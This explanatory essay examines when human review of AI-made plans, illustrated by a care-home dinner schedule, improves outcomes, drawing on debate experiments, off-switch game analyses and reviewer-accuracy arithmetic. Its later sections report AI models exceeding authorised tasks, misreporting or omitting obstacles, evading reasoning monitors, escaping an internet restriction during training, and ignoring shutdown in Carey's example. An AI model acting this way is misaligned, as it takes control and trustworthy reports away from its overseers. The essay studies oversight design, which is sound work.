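Suppose the officials want to know whether a resident can have dinner at eight under the housing plan. One AI defends the plan by saying that residents can keep food in their rooms. Its opponent replies that provision 207 bans fridges and cookers from bedrooms. The defender answers that there is a fridge in the lounge. The opponent says that provision 88 closes the lounge at seven. An official looks up the two provisions and finds that the opponent is right.

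She learned this in a few minutes without reading the other 398 provisions. She didn't have to think of the fridge herself, because the opponent had an incentive to find the weakness in each answer. Every reply narrowed the dispute until it depended on a sentence she could check.

The officials then ask whether dinner at eight is worth the cost of a second kitchen shift. The defender argues that the same money would pay for another night nurse, and that most residents prefer to eat early. The opponent argues that the rest would lose a lifelong habit and the chance to eat with grown children who work until six. The officials check these claims and find them all true.

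She now understands the choice much better, but no provision settles it. Whoever speaks last may influence her, just as the order of cases influenced the philosophers. The debaters may also try to win by overwhelming her with claims, as the most persuasive AI systems did in experiments on policy opinions. She could limit the length of their answers and repeat the debate with the speaking order reversed.

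### Trials of debate and other oversight methods

Before researchers had strong AI debaters, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested a simpler method in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They let people question an unreliable AI assistant while answering multiple-choice questions. Those people did substantially better than the model alone or people without help. The same year, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that a single exchange of arguments didn't help people answer hard questions about long texts.

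Akbir Khan and colleagues had more success in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read. Two AI debaters could read the story and quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 percent. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

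The result is encouraging, although the models are now old. The judges could rely on the genuine quotations, as they could on the walls in the maze. Quotations can also help officials judge the text of a plan, but officials can't quote the experience of people who haven't moved in yet.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 assessed factual claims about it. Some heard a debate, while others heard from a single AI consultant that argued for one side. Among judges with mainstream views, debate raised accuracy from 64.2 to 71.1 percent, while consultancy lowered it from 63.4 to 55.9 percent. Sceptical judges benefited less, though debate made them less overconfident. An official who is sure that old people like to eat early may be the least willing to accept the opposing debater's evidence, despite perhaps needing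 it most.

Researchers often use weaker AI models in place of human judges because this is cheaper and faster. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report that the two respond differently to debate, which makes this substitution risky. A debate method that fails with AI judges might still help people, so tests of plan review should include human judges.

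AI judges are still useful for studying what happens as the gap in ability grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a contest and use Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If the overseer has rating R₁ and the AI it oversees has rating R₂, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

An overseer has a 50 percent chance of winning a contest if its rating in that contest equals its opponent's, and a one in 11 chance if its rating is 400 points lower. Engels and colleagues estimated how ratings depend on a model's general ability in four oversight games: debate, the hidden-role game Mafia, a task in which one AI hides a flaw in code, and a wargame.

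They also studied *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. When the strongest model was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, they estimated a success rate of 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10 percent for hidden code flaws and 9.4 percent for the wargame. These rates depend on the design of the games and don't apply directly to care plans, but they are a reason not to assume that a chain of AI reviewers can make up for any gap in ability.

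### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The debate about dinner worked because the opponent could point to the provisions that refuted the defender. A dishonest debater could instead make an argument that must contain a mistake, but one that neither side can find. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates with the question of whether a number is prime.

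Suppose a debater claims that 8,051 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a divisor between 2 and 89, so the debater splits this range into smaller ones and claims that none contains a divisor. An opponent who knows that 83 divides 8,051 can pick the range that contains 83 and win.

The opponent may be able to show with a quick test that a number with hundreds of digits isn't prime, yet have no practical way to find a divisor. It then knows that at least one of the debater's claims is false, but not which. If there are 1,000 ranges and only one contains a divisor, an opponent that picks a claim at random will choose a true one 999 times out of 1,000, so it will usually lose the debate even though it is right that a claim is false.

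In *Prover-estimator debate*, the prover still divides its claim into smaller ones, but the opponent, now called the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim.

Here the estimator could give each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9 percent chance of being true. The prover can't show which probability is wrong unless it knows where the divisor is. But with a 0.1 percent chance of error in each claim, about one of the 1,000 should be false. The judge therefore has no reason to accept that the number is prime, and the prover gains nothing by hiding a mistake that neither it nor the estimator can find.

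This is a mathematical result about idealised debaters, and the proof requires that small errors in the probabilities don't change the final answer. The method could help with a plan whose supporters claim that each of its 400 provisions is harmless. If each provision were given a 1 percent chance of seriously upsetting residents, the expected number of problems would be about four, and nobody would have to identify them. The method would not help if every provision were tolerable on its own and residents were unhappy only because of the combination. In that case, all 400 claims would be true, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that the whole plan is harmless.

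### Judging values without an answer key

Researchers could count correct judgements in the debate trials because they could check them against a multiple-choice answer, the text of a story or the scientific evidence about COVID-19. Fok and Weld use an older distinction from research on groups to explain why this matters. In an *intellective* task, such as a mathematical puzzle, someone with the right answer can show the others that it is right. A *judgmental* task, such as a moral or aesthetic judgement, has no demonstrably right answer.

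The dinner question involves both facts and judgement. The number of residents who now eat after seven and the cost of a second kitchen shift are facts. The trials give some reason to expect that debate would help the officials get these facts right, especially if they can check the sources. Whether the residents' choice is worth the cost is a matter of judgement, and 88 percent accuracy on questions about stories doesn't show how well debate would help with that.

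Groups usually settle questions of judgement by reaching agreement. But officials who have never lived in a care home might easily agree that an early dinner is a minor inconvenience. Agreement would be better evidence of the intended values (V) if the group included residents and reached the same conclusion when the order and wording of the report changed.

Researchers could test AI help on such questions by comparing people's first verdicts with later, better-informed ones. They could ask some officials to judge the dinner hour after a debate, others after a critique, and others after reading only the mismatch report. All of them would then live under the proposed routine in an existing home for a month and judge it again. The most useful method would be the one whose first verdicts came closest to the later ones. The later verdicts would still be imperfect evidence of what residents want,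 because the officials would know all month that they were going home.

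## When a human veto improves the outcome

Even with an honest report and AI help, the officials will sometimes approve a bad plan or reject a good one. Whether their review is still worth having depends on how often they are wrong, how much harm a bad plan would do, and what happens when they reject a plan.

### Acting, stopping or asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the basic calculation as a game between a robot and a person. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure how much a particular action is worth to her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Switching off is worth 0, whoever does it.

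Suppose a robot has a plan that is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or +1 on average. If the robot first asks a person who is never wrong, that person will allow the plan if it is good and veto it if it is bad, so asking is worth 0.7 × 10, or +7 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking such a person is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

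The proof assumes that the person knows what the action is worth. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this explicit. Nature draws the value at random, the person knows the result, and the robot knows only the odds. Officials reading about a new kind of care home know much less about its value than the proof assumes.

A planning oracle also differs from the robot because it ranks plans by its stated objective (U) without allowing for the possibility that U is wrong. But the officials can do the same calculation with their own estimates to decide whether a plan needs review.

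### How accurate the reviewer has to be

Suppose the reviewer is right with probability p, whether the plan is good or bad. Asking is then worth

0.7 × 10 × p − 0.3 × 20 × (1 − p) = 13p − 6

This beats acting without review (+1) when p is above 7/13, or about 0.54, so a reviewer only slightly better than a coin toss would be worth consulting.

If the bad outcome is −200 instead of −20, acting without review is worth −53, so the best alternative to a review is to do nothing. Asking for a review is worth 67p − 60, which is positive only when p is above about 0.90.

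More generally, let A be the size of the good outcome multiplied by its probability, and B the size of the bad outcome multiplied by its probability. A human veto improves the expected outcome only if the reviewer's accuracy exceeds the larger of A and B, divided by A + B.

| Chance that the plan is good | Value if good | Value if bad | Acting without review | Asking | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
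| 70% | +10 | −20 | +1 | 13p − 6 | 54% |
| 70% | +10 | −200 | −53 | 67p − 60 | 90% |
| 99% | +10 | −20 | +9.7 | 10.1p − 0.2 | 98% |

Human judges were right 88 percent of the time in Khan and colleagues' debates about stories, but people who had no way to check very difficult answers did little better than a coin toss.

The last row is like an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool. The car can be fairly sure that it should keep driving, and the toddler would press a big red off button for no good reason, so the car shouldn't have one.

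Using a single p hides an important assumption about which mistakes people make. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a "noisily rational" person, who mostly errs when little is at stake. She approves an action of value U_a with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U_a/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 10, she approves a plan worth +10 about 73 percent of the time and one worth −20 about 12 percent of the time. She would approve the −200 plan about twice in a billion reviews, so even with that plan as the bad outcome, asking her is worth +5.1. A reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time regardless of the stakes would make asking worth −6.4.

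The noisily rational model fits a plan with locked bedroom doors, because almost anyone would object to them. It fits the fixed dinner hour badly, because the harm is spread over thousands of residents and many years and could be very large without being any more obvious to someone reading the plan. For plans like that, it is safer to assume a fixed error rate.

The calculation also leaves out the delay and the officials' time. If these lower the value of the outcome by 2 points, the accuracy needed in the first example rises from 54 to 69 percent.

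### An AI that sees no reason to ask

In the off-switch game, the robot uses its own beliefs to decide whether to ask for human review. Suppose it is 99 percent sure that a plan is good when the real chance is 70 percent. With a reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time, it calculates that asking is worth 8.9 and acting is worth 9.7, so it acts. At the real odds, asking is worth 5.7 and acting is worth only 1. An overconfident AI can therefore skip a review that would have improved the expected outcome.

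*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that estimates people's preferences with machine learning. When people sometimes choose badly, the robot leaves its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. But designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with no idea what people want can't tell which action to propose, and that the loss grows with the number of possible actions. An AI planning care for a whole region has a great many actions to choose from.

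In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) studied what happens when the AI's beliefs contain an error. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In his example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. The person knows which and can advise the AI. There is also a 10 percent chance that a programmer's sign error makes the AI count the −50 outcome as +54.

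An AI with this error expects at least 2 from the risky action, so it takes that action whatever the person says. The action leads to the −50 outcome 5 percent of the time, which contributes an average loss of 2.5. No outcome in the game is worth more than 2, so the person loses on average however well she advises the AI. If she tells it to shut down, it carries on because it expects more reward from the risky action.

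Carey then hard-codes the AI to shut down whenever the person tells it to. The person can now ask for the safe action and shut the AI down if it does something else, which is worth 0.9 on average. But the protection fails if the AI can avoid situations where the shutdown button works. Giving the AI a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong. Giving it exactly the reward it would otherwise have received works if avoiding the button reduces its reward, but not if avoiding the button brings a small gain, such as from using the button's hardware for something else.

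There is a good argument for not letting the AI decide whether its plans are reviewed. A rule requiring signed approval for every plan is short enough for people to check line by line, whereas nobody can check everything an AI believes about human values.

The AI may also learn less from people's decisions than they expect. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers an AI that watches what a person ordinarily does and tries to work out which of two goals she has. If her action would be best under either goal, watching it can't make the AI certain of her goal, even if she never makes mistakes. An official might approve the housing plan because she thinks mealtimes don't matter, or because she thinks they matter less than falls. The AI can't tell which from the approval alone, so it shouldn't treat approval of one fixed dinner hour as permission for others.

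### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Officials may know the residents, while the AI has information about how the kitchen rota affects visiting hours. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when information is split this way, an AI that always asks can produce worse outcomes than one that sometimes acts without asking, even if the person is perfectly rational and the AI's goals match hers exactly.

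In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code written for one of the versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

| Her version | AI has code for 1.0 | AI has code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
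| 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human has to decide without knowing which code it has. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth +1 on average. If the AI instead runs code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for 2.0, her policy stays the same but the average rises to +7/4, because the AI acts alone only when the worst result is a harmless failure.

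Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information can lead the AI to ask less often. In a variant with three versions, when she sees only whether hers begins with 1 or 2, the best policy is for the AI always to ask. When she can see the full version number, the best policy is for the AI to run one kind of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but anyone who counted how often the AI asked would think oversight had become worse.

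They also prove that if the AI can tell the person everything it has observed, it loses nothing by always asking. In the file example, it only has to say which code it has. She then agrees only in the two cases where the code suits her computer, so asking every time is worth (3 + 5) ÷ 4, or +2, which is higher than the value of any policy without the message. A mismatch report would do the same for the care plan if it is truthful and includes the information the officials lack. The guarantee doesn't cover messages that carry only part of the information. In some of the games, allowing the AI one additional message changes the best policy from always asking to almost never asking.

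The results assume that the person and the AI share a goal, but officials can't be sure they do. In the file example, requiring the AI to ask every time loses ¾ of a point if the AI can't send a message. That loss seems reasonable in exchange for protection against an AI that skips the review because its objective is wrong.

### Ten bad plans in ten thousand

Bad plans are harder to stop when they are rare. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 plans a year, mostly small ones such as staff rotas and menus, and 10 of them are bad. The AI flags 90 percent of the bad plans and 2 percent of the good ones. Officials read only the flagged plans and correctly judge 80 percent of both the good and the bad ones.

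| | Bad plans | Good plans |
|---|---|---|
| AI submits | 10 | 9,990 |
| AI flags | 9 | about 200 |
| Officials stop | 7.2 | about 40 |
| Go ahead | 2.8 | about 9,950 |

Only about 4 percent of the flagged plans are bad. An official who approved every flagged plan without reading it would be right about 96 percent of the time but would stop none of the bad ones, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer. After a hundred false alarms, a conscientious official may well start to skim. If officials stopped only 50 percent of the bad plans they reviewed, 5.5 would go ahead instead of 2.8.

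The officials also stop 40 good plans, so the region loses the benefit of those plans. If a good plan is worth +10 and a bad one −200, the officials prevent 1,440 points of harm and lose 400 points of benefit. If a bad plan is worth only −20, they prevent 144 points of harm and still lose 400, so the region would be better off without the review. With these error rates, the review improves the outcome only if a bad plan does more than about 56 points of harm. It works better if the officials can send a good plan back with a question instead of rejecting it, because most of the benefit is then delayed rather than lost.

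The AI and the officials may also fail to notice the same things. Suppose half of the 10 bad plans take away the residents' say over their day, and the AI flags none of those because it doesn't recognise the loss. The officials might respond by reading all 10,000 plans. How much that helps depends on whether they recognise the loss themselves:

| Bad plans that go ahead | Officials read flagged plans | Officials read every plan |
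|---|---|---|
| Only the AI has the blind spot | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| The AI and the officials share it | 6.4 | 6.0 |

At ten minutes each, reading every plan takes about 1,670 hours instead of about 30. If the blind spot is shared, the extra work stops only 0.4 more bad plans on average. A second AI may not help either, since models tend to share mistakes about social norms. Adding a few residents to the panel would probably help more, because they are less likely to overlook what the officials overlooked.

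A shared blind spot is also hard to detect beforehand. To estimate that the AI flags 90 percent of bad plans, testers have to give it plans with known faults, and they can include only faults they have thought of.

### Making mistakes less costly

Reducing the harm of a wrong approval may be easier than making the officials more accurate. For the plan with a 30 percent chance of a −200 outcome, the officials need to be right 90 percent of the time. If they could undo the plan after a month, limiting the total loss to 20, they would need to be right only 54 percent of the time.

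Reviewers also have to notice the problem and be willing to act on it. If they undo only half of the bad plans they approve, the average loss is 110, and the accuracy needed is about 83 percent. Some plans that look reversible are not. The region could reopen a kitchen within a week, but if it has sold the old homes and the staff have found other jobs, residents can't go back. It would be safer to keep the old homes until the first residents have lived in the new housing for a year.

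A small trial limits the loss and shows the officials what the plan does. Suppose they try the plan in one home, where a bad plan loses 2 points, and the trial exposes a bad plan 80 percent of the time. The average loss from approving a bad plan falls from 200 points to about 42, and the accuracy needed falls to 64 percent. The officials could also ask residents an open question, such as what they miss, to learn about harms they didn't think to measure.

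OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a staged release of an AI model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI planned to let a group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work before extending access to others for defensive purposes. It also set up monitoring that could stop potentially unauthorised activity. Releasing the model in stages gives OpenAI a chance to find problems while few people have access to its full abilities.

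Narrowing a plan lowers the accuracy its reviewer needs when some of the harm comes only from scale. If a plan for one town has a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm, A and B shrink together and the accuracy needed stays the same. Suppose instead that the housing would do 2 points of harm in each of ten towns, but 200 if it replaced every other kind of care in the region, because unhappy residents would have nowhere else to go. Approving one town at a time and keeping the alternatives open would then lower the accuracy needed from 90 to 54 percent. Officials are also likely to judge a plan for one town more accurately.

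Finally, officials can be cautious if rejecting a plan does little harm. Suppose they approve 60 percent of good plans and 2 percent of bad ones. They judge about 71 percent of plans correctly, well below the 90 percent that seemed necessary in the −200 example. But the review is worth 0.7 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.02 × 200, or +3, because nearly all their mistakes are rejections of good plans.

The veto helps here because doing nothing is worth 0. If the existing homes were failing, every good plan the officials rejected would leave people in them. Having an ordinary plan ready, such as more home visits, would make it easier to refuse the ambitious one. The officials should also decide beforehand that no reply counts as a rejection, so that a plan doesn't go ahead because an official was away.

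### Keeping to the approved plan

All these calculations assume that a rejected plan doesn't happen and that an approved one happens as described. That is less certain if an AI also carries out the plan. Suppose the officials approve a version that keeps the kitchen open until nine, and an AI manages the staff. If a cook resigns and the AI cuts the late shift, dinner is at half past five after all, though nobody approved that time.

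In the −200 example, acting without review is worth −53, and a perfect reviewer raises this to +7. If the AI follows the verdict with probability s, and otherwise does what it would have done without a review, the result is worth 7s − 53(1 − s). This is above zero only if s is above about 0.88, so even with a reviewer who is never wrong, the result is negative if the AI ignores more than about one verdict in eight.

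OpenAI had this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed for long tasks with little human help. It planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved the release in September after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do without checking back, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

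According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain also said the model had become less "lazy" when a task got difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against unauthorised behaviour. This trade-off matters for approved plans because when the cook resigns, a persistent AI looks for another way to finish the job, and the easiest way may be one the officials would have refused.

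GPT-6 Astra, the version before GPT-6.1, had looked much better. OpenAI's 3 September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 percent of the time when OpenAI tested it without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days later, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The trouble with GPT-6.1 within the same month shows why officials would need to repeat such tests for every new version.

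OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then resumed training its most capable models after a pause, with their internet access cut off. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It was also better in some tests at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

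An AI that omits obstacles might report that dinner service is running without mentioning that the cook has left. The officials therefore need an independent record of what the AI did, such as the kitchen's timesheets, to compare with the plan. Preventing the AI from making certain changes is safer still. For example, if the rota system rejects any schedule without a late shift, the AI has to come back to the officials when the cook leaves.

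Where the system can't block a step, somebody has to stop it in time. On 20 September a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to have no internet access during training, got around the restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Such a delay hardly matters for a dinner rota, which the officials can correct before the next evening, but it is long enough for an AI to sign a contract or cancel a lease.
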